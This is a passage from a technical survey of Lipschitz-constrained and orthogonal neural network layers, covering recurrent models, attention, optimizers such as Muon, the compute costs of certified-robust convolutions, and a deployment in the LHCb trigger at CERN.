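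*Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) takes another approach. When a network applies one matrix repeatedly, the eigenvalues determine whether signals grow or shrink exponentially in the long run, while the singular values limit what a single step can do. In an orthogonal matrix both have size 1. A non-normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular, can keep its eigenvalues at size 1 and still stretch some directions for a while. The matrix

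$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 1, and its hundredth power can lengthen a vector about 100 times. A matrix with an eigenvalue of 1.1 would lengthen one about 14,000 times. Such a network can thus amplify and mix signals in ways an orthogonal one can't, but its gradients may still grow, if more slowly.

Researchers still study unitary networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites the uRNN for its norm-preserving state and criticizes LSTMs for having no built-in bound on their gradients. Boissin and colleagues call orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers crucial for reliable recurrent networks, but the evidence they cite is limited, since two of the three papers concern image networks.

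### Linear recurrences with a bounded transition

The idea has had more influence in a different form. Newer recurrent models remove the activation between steps and place it between layers instead:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

With no activation between steps, the gradient through time is a product of the transition matrices $A_t$ alone, so activation slopes cannot shrink it. Linear steps can also be combined in any grouping, so a chip can process many of them in parallel during training, whereas recurrent networks with an activation at every step have to run in order.

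The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which Orvieto and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. It writes each entry as

$$\lambda = \exp(-e^{\nu} + i\theta),$$

where $\nu$ and $\theta$ are trained. The modulus is $\exp(-e^\nu)$, which is below 1 for every $\nu$, so the state can't explode. The modulus also sets how long the memory lasts. Over 1,000 steps, 0.999 leaves 37% of a signal and 0.99 leaves 0.004%. Training therefore starts with values close to 1.

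State-space models such as S4 and Mamba come from the theory of continuous-time systems but have similar transitions. In Mamba, released in late 2023, each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input. A value near 1 preserves that part of the state, and a value near 0 erases it. Mamba can therefore forget, which addresses the earlier objection, and the norm of every transition is still at most 1.

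### DeltaNet: erasing and reflecting

A diagonal transition treats every coordinate separately. DeltaNet, which dates from 2021 and became practical to train at scale in 2024, uses a matrix $S$ as its memory and stores values $v$ under keys $k$ of length 1:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

Multiplying $S$ by a key retrieves the value stored under it. After the update, multiplying by $k_t$ gives $(1-\beta_t)S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$, a blend of the old value and the new one. Values stored under keys perpendicular to $k_t$ stay the same.

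The transition $I - \beta kk^\top$ has eigenvalue $1 - \beta$ along $k$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so its norm is 1 for any $\beta$ between 0 and 2 (in more than one dimension):

- At $\beta = 0$ it is the identity and preserves the whole memory.
- At $\beta = 1$ it is a projection, which erases what was stored under $k$.
- At $\beta = 2$ it is a reflection, the building block of the oRNN.

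The bound depends on the length of the key. If $k$ had length 2, then $\beta = 1$ would give an eigenvalue of −3, and the memory could grow without bound.

The state-transition matrices in DeltaNet and Mamba originally had only eigenvalues between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2025) proves that a finite-precision linear recurrent network can't compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) at every length if its transition matrices have only nonnegative real eigenvalues. Parity is easy to compute with a state that changes sign at every 1, but this requires a negative eigenvalue.

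They then extended the range to include −1, which in DeltaNet only requires doubling $\beta$. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 256. On parity, both models went from roughly guessing to solving the task. On modular arithmetic, DeltaNet's score rose from 0.31 to 0.97, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba improved much less, as expected from a real diagonal matrix, which can flip and shrink coordinates but not rotate them. Two DeltaNet reflections in a row make a rotation. For example, reflecting across two lines 60 degrees apart rotates the state by 120 degrees. Three such rotations return it to the start, so the model can count in threes. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet with the extended range also trained stably on ordinary text, with competitive results.

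DeltaProduct, which Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies several of these transitions for each input. The researchers tested whether the model could track a series of shuffles, training it on 128 shuffles and testing it on up to 512. Swapping two items is a reflection, and rearranging five items takes up to four swaps, so a single layer needed four reflections per input to track five items. Four items needed only two reflections, because their rearrangements correspond to the rotations of a cube, and two reflections can produce any rotation in three dimensions. Each added reflection allows a wider range of transitions but lengthens the computation.

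### Use in large models

Several large language models now combine bounded recurrent layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and Qwen3.5, from February 2026, keeps this design. Gated DeltaNet multiplies DeltaNet's transition by a factor between 0 and 1, which lets the model clear its whole memory at once. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, uses the same ratio of layers but has a separate factor for each channel. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, use layers from Mamba-2, Mamba's successor.

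In all of these recurrent layers, the transition's norm is at most 1. The Qwen and Kimi models keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so they can preserve or erase but not reflect. Their transitions are exactly orthogonal only in the limiting case where a layer leaves its memory unchanged. The bound covers only the step from one memory state to the next. It stabilizes the memory over long texts but doesn't give the model a useful Lipschitz constant, because unconstrained layers produce the keys, values and gates.

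## Attention and large language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention layers let the tokens exchange information. For each token $x_i$, an attention layer scores every token $x_j$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns a weighted average:

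$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,W_V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is called the query, $W_K x_j$ the key and $W_V x_j$ the value, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. A convolution mixes positions with weights that stay fixed after training, whereas the attention weights $P_{ij}$ depend on the input, so a small change to a token can shift the average toward different values.

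### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite Lipschitz constant exists for this layer if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Three tokens with one number each are enough to show why. Let the tokens be $t$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the trained matrices to 1. The first token's scores are $t^2$, $ts$ and $-ts$. At $t = 0$ all three scores are zero, so the output is the plain average of the tokens, which is also zero. The slope of the output with respect to $t$ at that point is

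$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2s^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. At $s = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 changes the output from 0 to about 99, because almost all the weight shifts to the token at 100.

The second term of the slope is the variance of the three tokens. Kim and colleagues show that such a variance appears in the derivative for any number of tokens, and nothing limits how far apart the tokens can be. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't help. Kim and colleagues also expect training to become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

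### Layer normalization moves the problem

Most transformers normalize each token before attention by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. This limits the size of the tokens, which gives the attention layer a finite Lipschitz constant. But dividing by a small standard deviation can move tokens farther apart. For example, normalization turns $(0.001, -0.001)$ into $(1, -1)$ and $(-0.001, 0.001)$ into $(-1, 1)$, so two nearly identical tokens end up 1,000 times as far apart.

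In practice, software adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance before taking the square root. Kim and colleagues show that this makes layer normalization Lipschitz, but its constant can be as large as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 1,000 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. In a transformer with 24 normalization layers, these layers alone can multiply the product bound by $10^{72}$.

### Scoring by distance

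Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product in the score with a negative squared distance, $-\|W_Q x_i - W_K x_j\|^2/\sqrt{d}$. In the three-token example, this gives a distant token a tiny weight instead of a potentially dominant one. The slope at $t = 0$ is at most about 1.65 for any $s$.

The resulting layer, L2 attention, is Lipschitz if the queries and keys share one weight matrix. For Euclidean distance, the proven bound on its Lipschitz constant grows with the number of tokens $N$ roughly as $\sqrt{N}\log N$. With one 64-dimensional attention unit, 1,024 tokens and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound is about 75. It doesn't depend on the size of the tokens, but it is far above 1, and the bounds of the layers in a deep network multiply.

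To measure the loss in accuracy, Kim and colleagues trained transformers at a fixed learning rate to predict characters in the Penn Treebank. The table shows the test loss, where lower is better. For the last column, they divided each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound for ℓ∞ distance, where the bound is tighter.

| Layers | Dot product | L2 attention | L2 attention divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
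| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 12 | Failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | Failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

L2 attention lowered accuracy only slightly and made deeper networks trainable. Dividing by the bound lowered it more, though extra layers recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models and dataset were small, and only the attention layers had a controlled Lipschitz constant.

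### Cosine similarity and LipsFormer

LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, scores tokens by cosine similarity, which divides each query and key by its norm so that the scores can't grow with the input. As Luo and colleagues describe, it also replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm (which only subtracts the mean, like LayerCentering), gives each residual branch a small weight, and scales the initial weights by their spectral norms.

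Dividing by length causes the same problem near zero as layer normalization, so it also needs an $\varepsilon$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that LipsFormer's official code sets this constant to zero, which may leave the network with no finite bound. LipsFormer also constrains its weights only at the start of training. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) points out that the LipsFormer paper reports neither an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant nor its robust accuracy.

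### Keeping the inputs bounded

Ordinary dot-product attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, so another option is to keep the tokens within a known range. Kim and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on that range, which differs from layer to layer. Squashing the tokens with a sigmoid would keep them in a fixed range, but it can make gradients vanish.

Known bounds on the Lipschitz constant of self-attention vary widely. *SpecFormer* (2024) derives one that grows with the square of the input magnitude and with $N(N+1)$, where $N$ is the sequence length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* proves that the constant grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, and that this rate is tight for reasonable sequence lengths. For an image split into 196 patches, $N(N+1)$ is about 39,000 and $\sqrt{N}$ is 14.

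Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, reach a constant of 1, in a limited sense. Their layer updates a token $x$, given context tokens $y_j$, by

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \eta\sum_j P_j\,Ay_j, \qquad P_j \propto e^{x^\top A y_j}.$$

This is a gradient step on a convex function, like the CPL layer. Its Jacobian is $I - \eta C$, where $C$ is the weighted covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$. This covariance makes ordinary attention steep, but here the step subtracts it from the identity. If $\eta$ is at most $2/\max_j\|Ay_j\|^2$, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian lies between −1 and 1.

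Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers built from such layers can approximate any scalar-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ and Lipschitz in the context. The constant of 1 applies only when $x$ changes while the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, the guaranteed constant is finite but may be well above 1. An attacker who alters an image changes all its tokens at once, so the context changes too.

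### Has anyone certified a transformer?

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. The results that Menon and colleagues collected at radius 36/255 fit this assessment:

| Network | How it mixes positions | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CRA, CIFAR-10 | CRA, CIFAR-100 | CRA, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Convolution | 75.1% | 58.3% | 31.7% | – |
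| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1% | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8% | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

CertViT and the BCOP network have the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but CertViT's certified robust accuracy (CRA) is 25 points lower, even though it has 41 million parameters and BCOP has 2 million. *CertViT* (2023) attributes the gap to the high Lipschitz constant of attention, and adds that simply lowering this constant leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low.

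LipShiFT replaces attention with shifts, as LipNeXt does, although Menon and colleagues call it a transformer. They multiply its estimated Lipschitz constant by the share of units left active by dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. This scaling is valid only if the deployed network shrinks its signals by the same factor.

Two other approaches do certify attention. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes the layer's linear maps orthogonal, bounds the softmax separately, and reports better certificates than earlier methods on language tasks. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues bound the layer's sensitivity around each input, so they don't need a global Lipschitz constant. This gives nontrivial certificates for vision transformers with ordinary attention.

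Randomized smoothing avoids the problem, and the smoothed vision transformers with the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet use ordinary attention.

Lipschitz transformers can also be useful outside robustness certification when a network must not be too sensitive to effects that theory predicts poorly. Qureshi and Nachman (2026) built one to classify particle jets, and it outperformed an earlier Lipschitz network designed for the same purpose.

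### Training a language model under an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested how well a transformer can predict text if training never lets its Lipschitz bound exceed a preset value. They removed layer normalization and changed three other parts:

- Each residual block computes the convex combination $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac{1}{N}\phi(x)$, where $N$ is the number of blocks.
- Attention divides its scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$ and its output by 3, which makes it 1-Lipschitz as long as the queries, keys and values have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of at most 1.
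- The activation function, GELU, can have a slope of up to 1.1289, so they divide its output by that number.

They also limit the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. The most successful methods were spectral normalization and two versions of spectral capping, a new method that lowers only the large singular values. The "soft" version applies two polynomials in turn, $\sigma \to \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$ and $\sigma \to \sigma + \alpha\sigma^3$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 drops to 0.973, while 0.1 stays the same to five decimal places. This requires only matrix multiplications.

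They measure distance by the largest RMS change in any single token, so their bounds aren't directly comparable to the Euclidean bounds elsewhere in the field.

The constraint did little harm on small problems. A 2-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, although that baseline used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned.

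They then trained 145-million-parameter models on web text. The unconstrained baseline is a heavily optimized version of GPT-2, an early language model.

| Model | Norm limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | Infinite | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
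| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Modified architecture, no limit | None | Infinite | 0.7 billion | Diverged | – |

Enforcing a Lipschitz bound of 10 cut accuracy almost in half. Matching the baseline's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to give a useful certificate at any margin. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far lower, because the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter bounds to future work.

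The weight limits stabilized training. The same architecture diverged without them, and the constrained models trained without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards. The small activations might also suit low-precision arithmetic, but Newhouse and colleagues have not yet tested this. Their largest model is thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unknown whether training would remain stable at the larger scale.

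### Muon orthogonalizes the updates

Two related ideas have reached very large models. The first is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each weight matrix it keeps a running average of recent gradients. If that average has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, Muon updates the weights by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It approximates $UV^\top$ with a short polynomial iteration similar to Björck and Bowie's. If the average gradient has singular values 2 and 0.1, the update has two singular values of 1, so the weights move equally far in both directions. Ordinary gradient descent would move them 20 times as far in the first.

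The weights themselves don't become orthogonal. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.02$, a thousand updates in the same direction would add 20 to a matrix's spectral norm. Weight decay limits this growth by shrinking the weights slightly at each step. With decay strength $\lambda$, a norm of $w$ becomes at most $(1 - \eta\lambda)w + \eta$ after one step, and this bound stops growing at $w = 1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is 10, provided the polynomial's output never exceeds 1. The product bound for twenty matrices at this limit is $10^{20}$.

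Newhouse and colleagues found that Muon gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the standard optimizer, in experiments that included 2,400 small networks. They suspect that Muon's fixed update size is the reason, because the amount of growth a constraint has to undo is then known in advance.

DeepSeek used Muon to train its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made training faster and more stable. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a variant that orthogonalizes the query and key updates separately for each attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel), and cites GLM 5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that this works better. MuonClip, which Moonshot developed for a trillion-parameter model in 2025, also constrains the query and key weights directly to stop attention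 scores from exploding. The scores can explode because attention has no Lipschitz constant, and MuonClip does not give it one.

### Manifold-constrained hyper-connections

The second idea concerns skip connections. Hyper-connections replace the single stream of information that runs past each layer with $n$ parallel streams, stored as the rows of a matrix $X$. A layer $F$ reads a combination of the streams and writes its result back to them:

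$$X \;\mapsto\; BX + C\,F(AX).$$

The $n \times n$ matrix $B$ mixes the streams. If $B$ is unconstrained, its effect can compound from layer to layer. *cmHC* (2026) attributes the unstable training of hyper-connections to this matrix.

In December 2025, DeepSeek researchers proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which make $B$ doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which *mHC-SSM* (2026) lists as one reason for the choice. Permutation matrices are orthogonal, so $B$ has a spectral norm of at most 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so this bound holds at any depth, as *mHC-lite* (2026) notes.

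These matrices are 1-Lipschitz but usually not orthogonal. For example,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 1 and 0.4. It preserves the average of the two streams but shrinks their difference, and after ten such layers only a ten-thousandth of the original difference remains. New differences can arise only from what the layers write back.

To compute $B$, DeepSeek's models make all entries of a free matrix positive with the exponential function, then run 20 rounds of rescaling, first the columns and then the rows, to make each sum to 1. For the positive matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, the column sums are 1.067 and 0.933 after one round and 1.005 and 0.995 after two. *TBP-mHC* (2026) points out that a finite number of rounds doesn't guarantee an exactly doubly stochastic matrix. If the rows sum to 1 and no column sum exceeds 1.01, the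 spectral norm is at most $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. This error is harmless for stability, but a certificate would have to account for it.

The *DeepSeek-V4* models use both mHC and Muon, but neither method bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Muon limits only the size of each update, and mHC does not constrain the layers that $F$ stands for, including attention.

Even the mixing step of mHC need not be 1-Lipschitz, because the model computes $B$ from $X$. Suppose two streams hold 10 and −10, and a slight change in the input turns $B$ from the identity into the matrix that swaps them. Both matrices have spectral norm 1, but the output moves by about 28. Attention similarly fails to be Lipschitz because its weights, which also form an average at every input, can change abruptly from one input to the next.

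## Compute, memory, missing features and adoption

Convolutional networks avoid attention's problem because nearly every part of them has a 1-Lipschitz version. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. 1-Lipschitz layers slow training, some need a lot of memory, and most can't replace every kind of convolution that common architectures use.

### Seven layers under the same time limit

Researchers usually choose their own network and training schedule when they test a new layer, so a higher score may only reflect a larger network or longer training. Prach and colleagues ran the fullest controlled comparison to date. They built the same convolutional network from each of seven layers (AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC), with the same loss, optimizer and MaxMin activation. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.6 million to 100 million parameters. Each trained on CIFAR-10,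 CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, so networks with slower layers processed fewer images in the same time.

Prach and colleagues also analyzed what takes up each method's running time. For every image, AOL and BCOP run one ordinary convolution. CPL and SLL run two, and SOC runs five during training and twelve at inference, one for each term of its series. Cayley and LOT process each frequency separately, so the filter's width doesn't affect the amount of computation.

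Each layer must also convert its free parameters into constrained weights at every training update. With $c$ channels and images $s$ pixels wide, AOL, SLL and BCOP need on the order of $c^3$ multiplications for this, whatever the image size. Cayley needs about $s^2c^3$, because it orthogonalizes a matrix at every frequency. LOT needs about $40s^2c^3$, because it runs ten Newton steps on each matrix. CPL and SOC only estimate a norm, so the number of multiplications grows with $c^2$, as it does for an ordinary convolution.

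When the computation needed to enforce the constraint grows cubically with network width, it grows faster than the convolution's, so wider networks spend a larger share of their time on the constraint. The largest networks in the comparison are eight times as wide as the smallest. In two hours, they completed about a quarter as many passes through CIFAR-10 with CPL, and about 1/21 as many with Cayley.

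The table gives these counts, along with each layer's highest CRA at 36/255 after 24 hours, over the four sizes.

| Layer | Passes in 2 hours, smallest network | Passes in 2 hours, largest network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 371 | 77 | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| CPL | 836 | 194 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| LOT | 222 | Out of memory | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
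| SLL | 735 | 79 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| AOL | 837 | 83 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| BCOP | 127 | 24 | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Cayley | 356 | 17 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |

The ranking depends on training time. With two hours of training on CIFAR-10, CPL led SOC 61.6% to 60.3%, but with ten hours SOC led 66.0% to 64.7%. The second-largest networks often did better than the largest, which trained on too few images in the time allowed.

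Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it is nearly as accurate as SOC and trains almost as fast as an ordinary convolution. They suggest SOC when computing power is plentiful, since each pass takes about three times as long as with an ordinary convolution. If prediction speed matters most, they suggest AOL or BCOP, which add no computation after training. However, CPL is highly sensitive to its starting weights. On CIFAR-100, one CPL network broke down numerically in both longer runs and ended at 1% accuracy, which is chance level.

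The study reports one score per setting, so gaps of about a point on a single dataset mean little, although SOC beat CPL on all three datasets. Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs and used one loss setting throughout, which may suit some layers better than others. Because of the time limit, the results also depend on the quality of each layer's code, and BCOP's published code was slow.

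Later comparisons are narrower. *LipKernel* (2024) reports that its layer had higher clean accuracy than AOL and orthogonal layers in small networks, but slightly lower accuracy and robustness than Sandwich layers. In one of the accuracy rankings in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), Sandwich came first with an average rank of 2.0, while orthogonal and SLL layers tied at 3.4. Sandwich's gradients had vanished in the network that Prach and colleagues used, so its usefulness seems to depend on the architecture. Lai and colleagues' results with generated images suggest that the choice of layer may also matter less with more data.

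### Why ImageNet is harder

A layer transforms its weights once per update regardless of batch size, so larger batches reduce the transformation's share of the total time. Larger images also reduce this share for AOL and BCOP, because they add work only to the convolution. Cayley and LOT don't have this advantage because they orthogonalize a matrix for each frequency, and going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies the number of frequencies by 49.

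Memory can be a tighter limit than training time. Backpropagation has to store the transformation's intermediate results, about $1.5s^2c^2$ numbers per layer for Cayley and $40s^2c^2$ for LOT. ResNet-34, a standard ImageNet classifier, shrinks its images to 56 by 56 pixels with 64 channels before its main layers. At that size, LOT would store about 514 million numbers per layer, or 2 GB in 32-bit precision. Later stages halve the image's width and double the channels, which leaves $s^2c^2$ unchanged, so LOT would need about 66 GB for the network's 32 main layers, not counting memory for the images themselves. A smaller batch wouldn't reduce this amount, because it doesn't depend on batch size.

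### Low precision

Unlike its two main predecessors, LipNeXt can take full advantage of bfloat16. This 16-bit format covers almost the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits.

LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalizes the product of these estimates. Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit precision to avoid overflow, but they don't explain why the overflow occurred. The lower-precision format has nearly the same range as the 32-bit one, so its coarser rounding is a more likely cause than the size of the numbers alone.

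BRONet, Cayley and LOT use complex numbers, which increase memory use and computation. Standard training software stores the real and imaginary parts in 32 bits each, so each complex number takes 64 bits, four times as many as a bfloat16 number. Multiplying two complex numbers also normally takes four real multiplications. LipNeXt needs only real matrix multiplications and shifts, which helps explain why a version with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 chips, while BRONet with 86 million parameters takes 10.5 minutes.

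### Missing features

Modern image networks rarely use only plain convolutions. They also change the number of channels and use strides, groups and transposed convolutions. Some use dilation, which spaces out the pixels a filter reads so that it covers a wider area. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* compares which of these features the published implementations support. "Partly" usually means the code emulates the feature by rearranging, padding or dropping channels.

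| Layer | Channel changes | Stride | Groups | Dilation | Transposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cayley | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| LOT | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| SOC | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Sandwich | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| SLL | No | No | No | No | No |
| AOL | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AOC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

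SC-Fac, a method from 2022, supports nearly everything in the table but has no public code. LipNeXt's optimizer handles only square matrices, so its blocks can't change the number of channels.

Each gap rules out some familiar architectures:

- ResNets, like most image classifiers, need strides and channel changes.
- ResNeXt and EfficientNet need grouped convolutions.
- U-Nets, which label every pixel of an image, need transposed convolutions to restore the image's size, as do many GAN generators and variational autoencoders.
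- CSRNet, which counts people in dense crowds, needs dilation, as does the segmentation network DeepLabV3.

Some features are missing only from the software. A filter with a dilation of 2, for example, applies an ordinary filter separately to four interleaved images, each made of every second pixel in both directions. If the ordinary filter is orthogonal, so is the dilated one, provided the padding is adjusted to match.

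Depthwise convolutions, which EfficientNet uses, are a problem for orthogonal networks because an orthogonal filter with one input and one output channel can only shift the image. The AOC workaround gives each input channel two output channels, then applies MaxMin and a 1×1 convolution that restores the original number of channels.

### What AOC and Orthogonium change

AOC computes an ordinary filter once per update, so its overhead doesn't depend on image or batch size. Its developers timed a slightly modified ResNet-34 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows time and memory as multiples of what ordinary convolutions need.

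| Layer | Batch size | Training time | Training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 128 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| BCOP | 128 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 128 | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 128 | 4.86 | 2.73 | 8.55 |
| AOC | 256 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| BCOP | 256 | 2.20 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| AOC | 512 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| BCOP | 512 | 2.03 | 1.38 | 1.48 |

Cayley and SOC ran out of memory at larger batches. AOC added about 70 milliseconds per step with batches of both 256 and 512 images, so its relative overhead halved as the batch doubled. At 512 images, BCOP added 566 milliseconds, eight times as much, although AOC builds its filters from the same pieces. AOC saves time by supporting strides directly and by merging small filters in parallel, whereas BCOP's original code merged them in nested loops.

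Boissin and colleagues report an overhead of about 10% in their description of Orthogonium, and give the factor of 1.13 for a batch of 256. But the timing table lists 1.13 for a batch of 512 and 1.25 for 256, so an overhead of 10% to 13% requires large batches.

AOC's accuracy depends heavily on the loss. With a loss chosen for accuracy, a network of 2.3 million parameters reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10, and one of 53 million reached 68.2% on ImageNet, but both had a CRA of zero at 36/255. With a loss chosen for robustness, a larger CIFAR-10 network had 74.0% clean accuracy and 64.3% CRA, and the ImageNet figures were 42.1% and 26.3%. LiResNet, at a similar size, reaches 35.0% CRA on ImageNet, so AOC is fast but its certified accuracy there is not yet competitive.

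AOC's direct support for strides also has a drawback in small networks. A strided AOC filter has fewer trainable parameters than BCOP's emulated version, and in the small network from the original BCOP paper, strided layers contain 84% of the convolutional parameters. Switching that network to AOC lowered its CRA from 58.3% to 49.2%. Turning off one of AOC's shortcuts restored the CRA but raised the overhead on ResNet-34 from 13% to 21%.

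Orthogonium is a PyTorch library that includes AOC and several other layers. It offers five ways to make a dense layer orthogonal, and versions of SOC, AOL and SLL with added features or faster convergence. A Sandwich layer without Fourier transforms was still in development when Boissin and colleagues described the library. They think scattered code has held the field back, because researchers copy code from repositories that are sometimes outdated and have no common way to compare methods. Orthogonium lets researchers swap one layer for another by changing a line of code, and its tests have exposed errors in published code.

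### What faster layers don't solve

A 13% overhead is small compared with the extra training that robustness takes. In the AOC experiments, the accurate CIFAR-10 network trained for 150 epochs and the robust one for 3,000. On ImageNet, the accurate network trained for 90 epochs and the robust one for 300. The robust CIFAR-10 network also had 18 times as many parameters as the accurate one.

Tuning adds to the work. Their procedure starts with no required margin and strengthens data augmentation (random changes to the training images) until the network no longer fits all of them. They then raise the margin, enlarge the network and train for longer until it fits the images again, repeating this cycle until the network is robust enough. Settings don't transfer well between layers. When they put AOC into LiResNet's training recipe, they had to divide the original loss settings by 10 because the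 Lipschitz bound was tighter. An architecture that works well for accuracy may also not work well for robustness, since the design that reached 91.5% accuracy reached only 47% CRA when they trained it for robustness.

Ordinary pretrained weights don't help much in building a 1-Lipschitz classifier. Suppose a pretrained layer has singular values of 5 and 0.01. Replacing its weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix changes both values to 1, which weakens the direction the layer amplified and strengthens the one it nearly removed. Dividing the weights by 5 makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but this only rescales its output and doesn't enlarge the certified radii. The pretrained network probably also contains normalization layers and skip connections that break the 1-Lipschitz bound. Developers of 1-Lipschitz classifiers therefore usually train from scratch.

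### A deployment at CERN

LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses Lipschitz networks in daily operation. It studies particles that contain a beauty quark. Each second, its detector records 30 million proton crossings with visible collisions, which produce about 4 terabytes of data. A software system called the trigger must cut this to 10 gigabytes per second, and the data it discards cannot be recovered.

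*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks used in the trigger's second stage to find beauty particles, which fly about a centimetre before decaying, from groups of two or three tracks. Both networks have hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units. The two-track network has nine inputs and about 4,900 trained parameters, so it is small enough for cubic-time operations to be practical.

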